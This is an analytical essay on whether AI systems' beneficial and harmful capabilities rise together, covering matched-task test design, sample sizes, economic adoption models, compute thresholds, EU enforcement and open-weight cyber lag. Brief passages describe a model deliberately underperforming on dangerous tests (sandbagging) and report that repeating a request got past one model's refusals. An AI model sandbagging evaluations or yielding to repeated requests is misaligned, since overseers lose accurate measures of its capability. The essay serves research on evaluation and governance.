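AI systems still seem to be improving at both mathematics and hacking. GPT-6 Astra reached the ceiling of a well-known test in each field but scored low on harder ones. While both capabilities are improving, each new system can add both value and danger. Which grows more depends on how fast each capability improves and how people use the systems.

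If only the beneficial capabilities stopped rising, building stronger systems would be hardest to justify, because they would add danger but little benefit. If the skills that stopped improving included defensive ones, such as repairing software, attackers would also pull ahead of defenders. Because many benefits take years to arrive, the plateau might not show up in real-world outcomes for a long time.

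If both sides stopped rising, new systems could do little that older ones couldn't. Existing systems could still become cheaper and easier to use, which would spread both their benefits and their dangers. Defenders would at least have time to catch up, since attackers' tools would have stopped improving.

If harm alone stopped rising, further progress would be safer, because new systems would add benefits without making any one attacker more dangerous. But the existing danger would remain, and how serious it was would depend on why harm had stopped rising. One possible reason is an obstacle that AI can't remove, such as the difficulty of getting materials for a biological weapon. Harm could rise again if those materials became easier to get.

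The other possible reason is that AI systems can already complete a harmful project nearly every time. Further improvement then can't add much to what one user can do, but it can increase how many people can do it. Suppose ten groups can afford a system that makes an attack succeed 90% of the time. If each group tries once, nine attacks succeed on average. Raising the success rate to 99% adds about one more. Making the original system cheap enough for 100 groups raises the average to 90.

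Some skills have already spread this way. In the 2025 persuasion experiments, extra training made an open-weight model small enough to run on a laptop at least as persuasive as a much larger version of GPT-4o. RAND's follow-up to its trial with novices suggests that hacking skills have spread this way too.

Other skills spread more slowly. First Proof (2026), a project that tests AI on research mathematics, gave five systems ten new problems in October. The best system solved nine. A system built on an open-weight model solved none, and reviewers judged it generally weaker than the leading model of December 2025. That puts it at least ten months behind, whereas Epoch had measured a lag of about four months across general tests in May. If a harmful skill spread this slowly, the few companies that had it first could control access for longer.

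## Which results would refute the claim

If beneficial or harmful capabilities were confirmed to have plateaued while the other kind kept rising, that would refute the claim that the two rise at equal rates. It might not refute the claim that they are inseparable, because a model with all the beneficial capabilities might still necessarily have the harmful ones. The versions make different predictions, so each needs its own test. Some results that seem to refute one version concern only another, or concern how models behave rather than what they can do.

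### What would count against each version

The association version fails if models that are better at beneficial tasks are no better at harmful ones. The clearest evidence would be a correlation near zero across many models of about the same age, with refusals switched off. If the measured correlation were exactly zero, 16 independent models would be enough for the 95% confidence interval to exclude a true correlation of 0.5, and 44 to exclude 0.3. Models from one family are not independent, so a real study would need more. The models also have to differ by more than measurement error. *evalci* (2026) reanalysed one public ranking and found that a third of the gaps between neighbouring models were not statistically significant.

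A weak positive correlation between benefit and harm, such as 0.2, would not refute the association version of the claim, but it would be far below the average correlations of 0.56 and 0.73 for ordinary benchmarks in the studies that *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* reviews.

Sehwag and colleagues found a correlation of about 0.10 between general ability and safe behaviour, but this doesn't refute the claim because it concerns propensity, not capability. Such correlations can also depend heavily on the choice of models. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026), an audit of safety tests for AI agents, found a correlation of −0.45 between capability and misaligned behaviour in 21 models, and +0.07 in 19 models added later. Pooling all 40 gave −0.16. The 95% interval for the change from the original figure runs from −0.25 to +0.78, so chance could explain the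 change. Anyone testing for a correlation should therefore choose the models before seeing their scores.

Current evidence is far from refuting the association version. *FUSE* tested twelve commercial models released over 41 months, and scores on its chemistry and biology questions rose within each of the three families with more than one model. Few of the questions concern specific hazards, but those questions alone rank the models in nearly the same order as the whole set does (a correlation of 0.93). The models range from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-5.5, though, and that spread in release dates probably inflates the correlation. At the top of the ranking, DeepSeek-V4-Pro overtook GPT-5.5 on the hazard questions, but by less than the standard error.

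The equal-rate version fails if benefit and harm repeatedly grow at different rates on matched tasks, in the same direction and by more than a margin fixed in advance. A strong correlation can't save it. A reader made a related point in the discussion below a post by adamk, Ren and colleagues (2024), *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, which presents the *Safetywashing* study. The slope of a line fitted to two sets of scores is

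slope = r × (spread of harm scores ÷ spread of benefit scores),

where r is the correlation and the spreads are standard deviations. If harm scores rose by exactly one point for every four points of benefit, r would be 1 and the slope only 0.25.

Comparing a saturated benchmark with a harder one, or trends from different years, can make growth look unequal without showing that it is. Still, the claim that beneficial and harmful capabilities grow at equal rates is closer to being refuted than the claim that they are associated. Mythos Preview's skill at exploiting flaws jumped from near zero, and performance on one series of offensive cyber tasks grew about half as fast as on METR's software series. However, AISI found similar rates in a fairer comparison, and none of these studies used matched tasks.

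A single model could refute the inseparability version, but it would have to match the best ordinary models on beneficial tasks, including those closest to the hazard, such as vaccine research. It would also have to fail the harmful tasks even with refusals switched off, with relevant documents to read, and after a determined attempt to retrain it. Two hundred independent tasks can be enough to establish this failure, because a model that fails them all probably has a true success rate below 1.5% on tasks of that kind.

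A model that adds little risk may still have harmful capabilities. The *Beam Model Technical Report* judges its model's contribution to biological-weapons capability "immaterial" compared with an existing open-weight model. That judgement is compatible with any level of harmful capability, because a model exactly as dangerous as the existing one would also add almost nothing. The filtering experiments come closer to refuting the claim, since some filtered models scored no better than chance on hazardous biology, but those models were too small to offer the full benefit.

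Failed attempts to separate beneficial capabilities from harmful ones can never prove that they are inseparable, because somebody may succeed later. The claim is easier to test if it includes a deadline and a list of tasks. For example, someone could predict that by the end of 2028 nobody will have built a model that matches the best 2026 models at vaccine research but fails every task on an agreed list of harmful tasks.

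The real-world version fails if actual benefits and harms grow at clearly different rates over a period long enough to cover the delays before each appears. Comparing percentage growth avoids deciding how many cured patients offset one attack on a hospital. But someone still has to add up very different harms, and a few rare disasters may dominate the total. If the chance of a catastrophic outbreak is 1% a year, the chance of ten years without one is about 90%. If AI had tripled the yearly chance to 3%, the chance of ten years without one would still be about 74%, so a decade without an outbreak would be weak evidence that AI had not raised the risk.

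A short period in which benefits rise and harms stay flat, as at the firms in Mosk's study of Project Glasswing, is therefore only weak evidence against this version of the claim. The NCSC's report of more AI-driven attacks in autumn 2026 is evidence for it. Of the four versions, this one is furthest from a decisive test.

### A test with matched tasks

A fair test of equal rates has to remove every difference between the two sets of tasks except what the result is for. It could work like this:

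1. Write pairs of beneficial and harmful tasks that need the same knowledge, such as repairing a flaw and writing an attack that uses it. Have skilled people do both, and drop pairs whose times differ much. Both halves should be equally easy to check, either by computer or by experts who don't know which model did the work.
2. Use one family of models that a developer trained in the same way at three or more sizes. With three sizes, researchers can check whether harm rises by a constant fraction of benefit, which might only mean that one test responds more steeply than the other.
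3. Switch off refusals and content filters, and run the models on secure computers that can't reach real targets.
4. Put equal effort into getting the best performance on both halves, with the same tools, time limits, number of attempts and hours spent improving the instructions.
5. Fix the scale, the number of tasks, the rules for excluding results and the largest difference that still counts as equal.
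6. Repeat the test on another developer's family of models.

Using one family follows adamk's suggestion in the same discussion that correlations make most sense among models trained with the same mix of techniques. Steps 3 and 4 matter because active safeguards or half-hearted testing can produce weak results. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a reporting standard under which developers would describe both their safeguards and their testing.

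*Lying Is Just a Phase* (Amin, 2026) is a cautionary example for step 5. Across eight models of one family, scores for reasoning and truthfulness had a correlation of −0.989. When Amin divided both scores by the width of the model's layers, the correlation became +0.963. The larger models are much wider, so dividing by width makes both scores fall together almost regardless of what the models can do. Amin acknowledges that this kind of division can create a spurious positive correlation. A researcher who chose the scale after seeing the data could therefore report either result.

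Some benchmarks pair harmful requests with harmless ones. *AgentHarm* (2024) rewrote each of its 110 harmful tasks as a harmless one on the same topic, so that researchers could measure skill without refusals lowering the scores. One harmless task is to find the website of a UK consular office and report a lost passport by email. But two tasks on the same topic can differ in difficulty, so a gap between their scores could come from either difficulty or purpose.

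### How close DualChem comes

DualChem, a chemistry benchmark from October 2026, matches beneficial and harmful knowledge as closely as possible, because the answer to each question could support either legitimate research or harm. Scale AI built it with a US government testing centre (Sehwag, 2026, *Introducing DualChem*). Chemists wrote 600 questions on subjects such as designing, making and purifying molecules. More than 30 models averaged about 50%, and the best reached about 67%, so the test can still measure progress. People with bachelor's degrees in chemistry scored about 32% on their own and about 48% with AI.

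That gain of 16 points is evidence of uplift on dual-use work, but it can't show whether AI helps research more than it helps people cause harm, because each correct answer counts towards both. If researchers used DualChem to measure both capabilities, the two would correlate perfectly and grow at identical rates whatever the models scored, so no result on it could refute the association or equal-rate version of the claim.

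A test of beneficial capabilities in the same field could supply a second score. OpenAI's *Can AI help scientists identify promising drug candidates?* introduced one, MedChemBench, in November 2026. It tests how well models read molecular structures, interpret experiments and choose which compounds to test next. But nobody has matched its problems with DualChem's for length, difficulty or required knowledge. If scores rose faster on one test than the other, a difference in any of these could be the reason.

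A better next step would be for chemists to write two follow-up tasks of equal length for each DualChem question, one that advances only the research use and one that advances only the harmful use. People would have to decide which use each task advances, because Sehwag reports that models and experts agreed only weakly when rating how serious a dual-use question was. Publishing the harmful tasks would be risky, so an independent body would probably have to hold them.

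### How many tasks the test needs

Suppose a small model and a large one each attempt n beneficial and n harmful tasks. If B and H are the shares they complete, the test measures

D = (B_large − B_small) − (H_large − H_small).

Equal growth predicts that D is zero. When the four scores are near 50%, each has a variance of 0.25/n, where n is the number of tasks per side. If the scores are independent, D has a variance of 1/n and a 95% margin of error of 1.96/√n, so halving the margin takes four times as many tasks. The margin is about 14 percentage points with 200 tasks per side and about 5 with 1,600. On the log-odds scale, these margins are about 0.55 and 0.2.

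| Tasks a side | 95% margin (points) | Margin if pairing halves the variance | True difference detected 80% of the time, without pairing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 | 24.3 | 17.2 | 34.7 |
| 101 | 19.5 | 13.8 | 27.9 |
| 150 | 16.0 | 11.3 | 22.9 |
| 200 | 13.9 | 9.8 | 19.8 |
| 1,600 | 4.9 | 3.5 | 7.0 |

*Can Benign Skills Induce Misaligned Behavior in LLM Agents?* (2026) uses sets of 65, 101 and 150 matched requests, though for a different purpose. The first three rows show how well sets of those sizes could detect a difference. If a new model gained 20 points on beneficial tasks and only 10 on harmful ones, a study with 150 tasks a side and no pairing would detect the difference about 23% of the time, compared with 98% for a study with 1,600 a side. The smaller study would also exaggerate any difference it did detect, because a result would have to reach 16 points to be statistically significant,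 while the true difference is 10.

A finding of "no significant difference" from fewer than 200 tasks a side is therefore very weak evidence for equal rates. Supporting equal rates requires an equivalence test, in which researchers decide beforehand how large a difference they would ignore, as *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) does for changes in models' behaviour. If they would ignore 5 points, the whole confidence interval has to lie between −5 and 5. An interval entirely outside that range refutes the claim of equal growth, and one that crosses a boundary leaves the question open. With 200 tasks a side and no pairing, the interval is 28 points wide, so it can't fit within the 10-point range.

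Pairing helps because both models attempt the same tasks, so some of the random variation in task difficulty cancels out. In 40 comparisons of models, *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) found that pairing cut the number of questions needed by a median factor of 2.15 (range 1.33 to 5.39). The table assumes that pairing halves the variance, which would cut the number of questions by a factor of 2, close to that median.

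Repeated attempts can help even more. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) distinguishes between noise from the choice of questions and noise from a model giving different answers to the same question. On a programming test with 164 questions, two models typically had to differ by 11 points for the gap to be significant. Pairing reduced this to 8 points, and averaging over repeated attempts as well reduced it to between 2 and 4. D compares two such gaps, so its margin would be about 1.4 times as large, or 3 to 6 points. A small set of good pairs may therefore be enough if testers can run many attempts, although ten attempts by five models at 200 pairs of tasks would take 20,000 runs.

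*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends at least 1,000 questions for a new test, after calculating that 969 would usually be enough to detect a three-point difference between two models. The paper puts one variance at 1/9, but its stated assumptions give 1/12, which lowers the figure from 969 to about 730. Comparing two gains doubles the variance, which raises the corrected figure to about 1,450 questions for each test.

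All these figures hold only if the tasks are independent. If many tasks use the same program or molecule, a model that understands one will tend to do well on the others. Miller found that accounting for such groups roughly tripled the standard error on one reading test. Researchers often miss such problems. *A Calibrated Instrument* cites a finding by Messing that the standard errors in typical evaluations are 40% to 60% too small. If so, a reported margin of 5 points should be about 8 to 12 points.

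### Errors that more tasks can't fix

Testing one family of models at several sizes removes most of the effect of release dates, but developers' training choices can still affect the results. If a company trained its models heavily on finding security flaws, attack and repair skills might grow at different rates. That would be evidence against equal growth in the models people use, but much weaker evidence against the idea that one general ability drives both skills, because the special training would have pushed one ahead. The developer would need to disclose what it trained the models to do, and testing a second family from another company would show whether the difference persists.

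Contamination occurs when test questions get into a model's training data. It could inflate beneficial scores more than harmful ones, because researchers often publish beneficial tests in full and keep dangerous ones private. Suppose a model can really do half of the beneficial tasks and has memorised the answers to a random tenth of the full set. It would score 55%, and the extra 5 points would look like growth. That error is as large as the margin with 1,600 tasks, and adding more tasks from the same leaked source wouldn't reduce it. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) recommends that independent bodies keep test sets under controlled access, which would protect both the beneficial and the dangerous tests.

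A model might also recognise a dangerous task as a test and deliberately do badly. If stronger models did this more often, harmful capability would seem to grow slowly, or even plateau, while it was keeping pace with beneficial capability. To check for this, testers could briefly train a copy of the model on a few harmful tasks and retest it on others. A large jump would suggest that the skill was already there. No jump would be less informative, because the model might still be hiding the skill. Unexpectedly slow growth in measured harmful capability therefore needs more checking than unexpectedly fast growth.

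### Whether a new definition can always rescue the claim

Nearly every skill has some harmful use, so a defender could protect the claim from any result. Suppose a filtered model matches the best models at vaccine research but fails every task on a list of steps towards a biological weapon. The defender could reply that its ability to reason about biology is itself a harmful capability. The claim would then be true by definition, but it would no longer predict which models are dangerous. Critics can also define harm so narrowly, for example as knowing the recipe for one toxin, that removing a single fact counts as a refutation.

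The objection that the claim can't be tested therefore holds only until both sides agree on a list of harmful tasks. The list can start from a source that neither side controls. *SoSBench*, for example, derives 3,000 hazardous requests in six scientific fields from existing laws and regulations. Laws differ between countries and can miss new dangers, so experts would still need to add tasks, and to do so before seeing any results.

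Registering the plan publicly makes later changes visible. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* recommends publicly registering the harm categories and decision rules to prevent people from reframing results afterwards. McCaslin and colleagues ask developers to state what would falsify their conclusions about a model, and whether they registered this beforehand.

Registration works best when the results can't exist yet. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) describes such a study on a different subject. The researchers tried their methods on 14 existing models and registered the data, settings and thresholds on 25 March 2026. They then ran the same analysis on six models released later, treating the first model as the main test and the other five as follow-ups. Researchers could similarly register matched tasks now and test them on the next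 family of models that a developer trains at several sizes.

Some disagreements about definitions are disagreements about which benefits matter. If a filter removes a model's knowledge of a dangerous virus family, one person may say the model has kept all the benefits that matter, while another may object that it can no longer help with vaccine research on that family. An experiment can't decide which benefits people should insist on keeping, but it can test whether a given set of benefits is separable from the dangerous knowledge. It could refute the claim that general medical skill is inseparable from that knowledge without refuting the same claim about help with those vaccines.

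## What the answer would change in AI governance

Even if researchers found in the matched test that beneficial and harmful capabilities grow at exactly the same rate, a government would not know how quickly it had to act. That depends on how close AI systems are to being able to do serious harm, how fast they are getting closer, and how long society needs to prepare.

If harm capability doubles at a steady rate, the time left before it reaches a dangerous level is

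time left = doubling time × log₂(dangerous level ÷ current level).

Suppose today's systems are at one-sixteenth of the dangerous level, so four doublings remain. If their capability doubles every 4.7 months, which was AISI's estimate for cyber tasks, they will reach that level in about 19 months. If it doubles every year, they will take four years. A country that needs two years to secure its hospitals would be too late in the first case and have two years to spare in the second. If systems were already at half the dangerous level, the country would be too late in both cases.

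The formula doesn't include the growth of benefits. Whether benefit and harm are linked matters mainly because, if they are, restricting the harm may also mean losing the benefit. Several economists have modelled that trade-off.

### When faster progress calls for slower adoption

Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, ask how quickly an economy should adopt a technology that might turn out to be disastrous. Each sector can use an old technology or a new one whose quality, Q_N, improves faster. A sector that adopts the new technology produces αQ_N but suffers damage of δQ_N if a disaster happens, where δ differs between sectors. It may also be unable to switch back. Every year without a disaster makes people more confident that none is coming.

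The best plan is to start with the sectors where a disaster would do least damage. At any moment, a sector should adopt if its δ is below a limit L. Rearranged slightly, the main equation for L is

α − r = µλη × [(L − α)/(ρ − g_N) + r/(ρ − g_O)].

Here r is Q_O/Q_N, µ is the current probability that a disaster is coming, λ is the yearly rate at which it would arrive, g_N and g_O are the two technologies' growth rates, and ρ is the rate at which people discount the future. The left side is the immediate gain from switching. The right side is the yearly chance that a disaster traps the sector, multiplied by what the sector would then lose. That loss is all future damage in excess of output, plus the value of the old technology the sector gave up.

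When g_N rises towards ρ, the term ρ − g_N shrinks, so the same excess damage counts for much more and L has to fall. Faster progress makes a future disaster worse. It also makes the loss from a short delay small compared with the huge gains still to come.

In Acemoglu and Lensman's example, the old technology grows by 2% a year and the discount rate is 4%. The chance that a disaster is coming starts at 20%, and its expected arrival is 20 years away. Half of the sectors would be trapped, and damages range from one to five times output. With those values, the equation gives these shares of sectors that should have adopted the new technology:

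| Year | New technology grows 2.6% a year | New technology grows 3.8% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 3% | 5% |
| 30 | 29% | 14% |
| 40 | 78% | 30% |
| 50 | 100% | 58% |

Adoption of the faster technology is slightly ahead at first, because the technology soon becomes much better than the old one. Adoption then falls behind, and takes almost 60 years to complete instead of about 40. These timings are only illustrative. Acemoglu and Lensman got their 20% figure by doubling a survey's median estimate of the risk of existential catastrophe, to allow for lesser disasters.

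The model links benefit and harm through its damage term, δQ_N, which grows exactly as fast as productivity. Acemoglu and Lensman defend this assumption by pointing out that people can do more damage by misusing a more capable technology. When they hold damages constant in an appendix, the result reverses and faster progress calls for faster adoption.

In another appendix, damages are still proportional to productivity but can be smaller than a sector's output. In sectors where they are smaller, faster progress again favours faster adoption, because the technology is worth using even after a disaster. The case for slowing down therefore requires that harm rises with benefit and is large enough to outweigh it.

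In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, firms adopt the technology too early because they bear only part of the damage they cause. A uniform tax can't fully correct this if firms lose least in the sectors that endanger others most. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest barring the most dangerous sectors from using the technology until a set date and letting the others decide for themselves. They add that faster adoption may be best if regulation can prevent misuse, which is what one would expect if harmful uses can be separated from beneficial ones.

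### Learning about harm by using AI

In that model, society learns about the danger just by waiting. Gans (2024) replies in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* that some harms appear only when people use the technology. Gans's model has two periods, and if AI is harmful, the chance of discovering this in the first period equals the share of society that adopts it.

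Suppose AI brings a benefit of 1 in each period, that it does damage of 3 if it is harmful, and that the second period counts for 90% as much as the first. If the chance that AI is harmful is 40%, full adoption loses 0.2 on average in the first period (1 − 0.4 × 3). But society then knows whether AI is safe. There is a 60% chance that it is, so the second period is worth 0.54 on average, and adoption gains 0.34 overall. Without learning, adoption would be worthwhile only if the chance of harm were below 33%. With learning, the limit rises to 49%. (The formula in the paper has a minus sign where its own payoffs imply a plus, which would put the limit at 90%.)

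This example assumes that society can stop using AI if it proves harmful. If adoption is permanent, the model's payoffs favour trying AI on part of society first. Expecting to learn from use would lower a planner's initial adoption from all of society to 59% if the chance of harm were 30%, but raise it from zero to 46% if the chance were 35%.

Gans is mainly concerned with harms such as job losses, misinformation and cyberattacks, which resemble those of earlier information technology. The argument works well for an AI tutor, which a university can withdraw if grades fall, but badly for an engineered pandemic, where the first clear sign of harm could be the disaster itself. Researchers can also learn about some dangers without wide adoption, through capability tests and trials with volunteers. Gans accepts that laboratory tests can work when conditions resemble real use, but expects them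 to miss harms that depend on how people change their behaviour.

In Gans's model, preparing for harm also makes it less important to learn whether AI is dangerous. If better backups or retraining schemes reduce the damage AI can do, there is less reason to adopt it early just to find out.

### When extra wealth stops being worth the risk

Nobody could learn from human extinction, which is the harm that Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, compares with economic growth. Suppose that using advanced AI for T years multiplies consumption by e^(gT) and leaves humanity with a chance of survival of e^(−hT), where g is the growth rate and h is the yearly risk of extinction. The best time to stop is when

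v(c) = g/h,

where v(c) is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. It is about 6 in the United States, where a typical estimate values a year of life at $250,000 and people consume about $40,000 a year.

If AI makes consumption grow by 10% a year and the yearly risk is 1%, g/h is 10. Society should then use AI until people are so rich that a year of life is worth ten years of consumption. If the risk is 2%, g/h is 5, which is already below 6, so society shouldn't use this AI at all.

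With a yearly risk of 1%, the stopping point depends on γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer.

| γ | Years of AI use | Consumption multiplied by | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 | 2% |

When γ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing. When γ is 2 or more, wellbeing approaches a maximum as consumption grows. The value of AI's benefits can therefore level off while its beneficial capabilities keep improving, but the risk of extinction does not level off with it.

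Jones also works out the largest one-time risk of extinction that would be worth accepting. With γ at 2, this risk is 4.9% for an AI that raises growth to 10%, and only 7.1% for one that makes consumption infinite. But if the AI that raises growth to 10% also halves the death rate, the acceptable risk rises to 29%. A longer life and a lower risk of extinction both give people more years to live, so medical benefits don't lose their value the way extra consumption does. The case for accepting risk is much stronger for an AI that would cure diseases than for one that would only make people richer.

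Jones describes the yearly risks as "completely made up", so the results show how the trade-off works, not how much risk to take. The model also leaves out the option of making AI safer first, which *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) examines. US policymakers value a life at about $10 million, so avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than a year of GDP per person. If that risk is spread over two decades, spending 5% of GDP a year to avoid it could be worthwhile, depending on how well the spending works. In most of the scenarios Jones considers, that paper's model supports spending at least 1% of GDP a year, even without counting future generations.

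### What compute thresholds assume

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) describes a useful threshold as a compromise between what deserves scrutiny and what regulators can measure. Danger is hard to measure, so the best-known legal thresholds use training compute. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic).

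That rule relies on something close to the association version of the claim, since it treats scale as a sign of danger. The correlations between general ability and hazardous knowledge give it some support, but scale is only a rough guide to general ability.

Supporters of compute thresholds think their simplicity justifies using them. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) argues that regulators can measure compute objectively and act early, whereas capability tests can miss dangers that nobody thought to test for. It recommends using capability tests to adjust the threshold over time.

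*The Closing Window* (2026) says a training threshold works only if advanced models require large computer clusters that governments can monitor, and models below the threshold are not dangerous. Developers could undermine the first condition by spreading training across many small clusters. The second may fail for specialised models. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) warns that some systems may be dangerous in one area despite low scores on general tests, for example because of the data their developers used.

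Developers can also make a model more capable by using more compute when they run it. *Beyond Training* (2026) reviews existing compute thresholds and finds none that imposes obligations based on that compute. A fixed threshold also covers more models every year. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), the training compute of leading systems has doubled about every six months, which would multiply it by 64 in three years.

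The EU has had trouble keeping its threshold for "systemic" AI models up to date. France and Germany wanted a higher threshold in 2025, according to *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025). In April 2026, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that tens of models would probably pass the threshold within months and that the Commission had not committed to updating it. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), from October, still gives the threshold as 10²⁵.

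The Commission gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. It can demand access to models and fine developers up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (WSGR Data Advisor, *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins*, 2026). But its evaluation unit had only 36 staff just before that date (Stan, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, 2026). As of October, the Commission had not yet requested technical standards for general-purpose models and was pointing developers to a code of practice instead (European Parliament Research, *AI Act*, 2025, since updated).

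The Act doesn't rely on compute alone. According to the European Commission's *Recital 111*, part of the law's preamble, regulators should adjust the threshold over time and supplement it with tests of capability. A developer can also contest the presumption by showing that its model's capabilities pose no systemic risk (Technology's Legal Edge, *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models*, 2025), which could in principle exempt a very large model without dangerous capabilities. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) adds that the models in this category may change with "potential societal adaptation", so the law also allows for society becoming better prepared.

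### Measuring danger directly and choosing who gets access

A capability threshold requires stronger safeguards once a model can do specific dangerous things. It works whether or not harmful capabilities rise with general ability, because testers measure the harmful capabilities directly. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all have safety frameworks that use such thresholds.

Berke, Haydon and colleagues (2026) propose a similar approach for governments in *Risk Thresholds and Policy Responses for AI-Enabled Biological Tools*. Their "if-then" plan, written for RAND, links specific hazardous capabilities of biological AI tools to policy responses, including steps to take before those capabilities arrive. They find that no existing mechanism ties safeguards to specific advances in these tools. The approach suits biology because a specialised model can be dangerous without being good at much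 else.

Direct measurement can be inaccurate if the tests are unsuitable or the model hides its skills. It also gives final results only after the developer has trained the model, whereas a regulator can estimate compute beforehand.

*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* points out that both kinds of threshold specify what developers should do but provide little guidance on who may use a capability. It proposes tiers of access that reuse the same thresholds and tests. Vetting users this way assumes that beneficial and harmful uses can be separated even if the capabilities can't. For example, a hospital's security team and a criminal may want the same skill for opposite purposes. Anthropic has operated three access tiers for security professionals since October 2026.

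The US government has also restricted access, though less systematically. In Aspen Digital's account of summer 2026, an executive order on 2 June set up a voluntary scheme for companies to share leading models with the government up to 30 days before release. On 12 June, the Commerce Department placed export restrictions on two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, after a report that users could get around their safeguards. The department lifted the restrictions on 30 June. OpenAI reportedly agreed to limit the release of GPT-5.6 until government testers had cleared it.

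Aspen Digital argues that such restrictions will become less effective as open-weight models improve. Attackers can download a model that nobody monitors, while defenders who rely on closed models have to plan for losing access. Aspen Digital wants the government to help defenders get AI tools, along with the training and staff to check what those tools find. The strength of this objection depends on how far open-weight models are behind closed ones.

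### How much time the open-weight lag gives defenders

The lag of four to seven months for the best open-weight model in mid-2026 comes from two kinds of cyber test in AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. The four-month figure comes from 70 short tasks, on which GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released in February. The seven-month figure comes from simulated attacks on whole networks, where GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released the previous November. AISI considers the network comparison weaker because there were fewer networks than tasks.

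Open-weight models were also cheaper. On tasks that both models always solved, GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task and Opus 4.6 cost $15.17. DeepSeek V4-Pro, another open-weight model, cost $0.28, compared with $12.50 for Opus 4.5. Safeguards hardly slowed the testers down. V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, but repeating the request a few times was enough to get past the refusal.

AISI describes the lag as time for defenders to prepare. Defenders with access to the best closed models can look for flaws before attackers can download a similar model. Four months is long enough to fix an urgent flaw. According to Aspen Digital, the median time to resolve flaws on the US government's list of known exploited vulnerabilities is 43 days, up from 32.

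But four to seven months is too short to clear a backlog as large as the one Project Glasswing created. Repairs can also come too late once a flaw is public. Aspen Digital cites a tracker showing an average of under a day from disclosure to the first attack, although that average presumably covers only the flaws that attackers exploit.

The lag may also be shorter than it looks. AISI made little effort to get the best performance out of the open-weight models, so it probably underestimated them slightly. Aspen Digital reports that Niels Provos reproduced some of Mythos Preview's findings with older commercial models by giving them better supporting software.

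If the lag between closed and open-weight models stayed the same, an open-weight model as good at hacking as Mythos Preview would appear between August and November 2026. AISI cautions that its figures can't predict whether open-weight models will match Mythos Preview's jump in capability, and Kimi K3, released in July, was still well behind the best closed models in early tests. Once a developer releases an open-weight model with that hacking ability, nobody can recall the copies, so defenders have only the lag to prepare for each new level of capability.

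### Which measures each outcome would favour

Some measures are worthwhile whether or not beneficial and harmful capabilities rise together. Faster patching, reliable backups and tests of harmful capability help when the danger is high or rising, and they give up little of AI's benefit. The value of other measures depends more on the answer.

If beneficial and harmful capabilities rise together, the case for broad limits is stronger. Compute thresholds become a better guide to danger, and there is more reason to stage the release of each new model while defenders prepare. The case for data filtering is weaker, because removing the dangerous capabilities would also remove much of the benefit. Vetted access remains useful because it restricts who can use a model rather than what it can do, but it would lose most of its value if an equally capable open-weight model were available.

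The best objection to broad limits is that they delay every benefit, including medicines that could save more lives than the limits would. Jones's figures show how much such benefits can matter. A country that slows down alone may also lose the benefits and still face attackers using models from other countries.

If beneficial and harmful capabilities can be separated, narrower rules would become more attractive. Regulators could require developers to filter out hazardous material, or to show that a model fails an agreed list of harmful tasks, and then allow wide use of everything else. Compute thresholds would be harder to justify, because they would burden safe large models and miss dangerous small ones. The EU's process for contesting its presumption that models above a compute threshold pose systemic risk would become much more important.

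However, a method for removing a dangerous capability doesn't protect against developers who don't use it. A single capable open-weight model that retains the hazardous knowledge could make it permanently available. Governments would still need to enforce a removal requirement, probably across borders, and researchers working on the excluded subjects would still need vetted access to a full model.

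If beneficial capabilities levelled off while harmful ones kept rising, the case for pausing the development of stronger models would be strongest. Governments could do more to spread the benefits of existing models, for example by helping schools and clinics use them well. The argument that each month of delay leads to more deaths would be weaker, at least where it depends on models becoming more capable. Jones's model supports similar caution if capabilities keep improving but only add wealth that people value less and less.

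It is hard to know whether a plateau in beneficial capabilities is real. Scores stop rising when a test reaches its ceiling, even if the capabilities keep improving, so a government could mistake the ceiling for a plateau and stop progress that was still producing cures. A pause could also weaken defenders if attackers kept getting better models from countries that had not paused.

If harm levelled off instead, the case for wider release would be stronger. In the version of Acemoglu and Lensman's model with constant damages, a faster-improving technology brings larger benefits without a worse disaster. Gans's case for learning through use would also be stronger, provided the harm was tolerable and people could reverse their decisions. Limits on training stronger models would lose most of their purpose.

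But harmful capabilities could level off when they were already very dangerous, and wide release would give more people access to them. Restricting access and improving defences could therefore still be urgent long after the most capable models had stopped becoming more dangerous.
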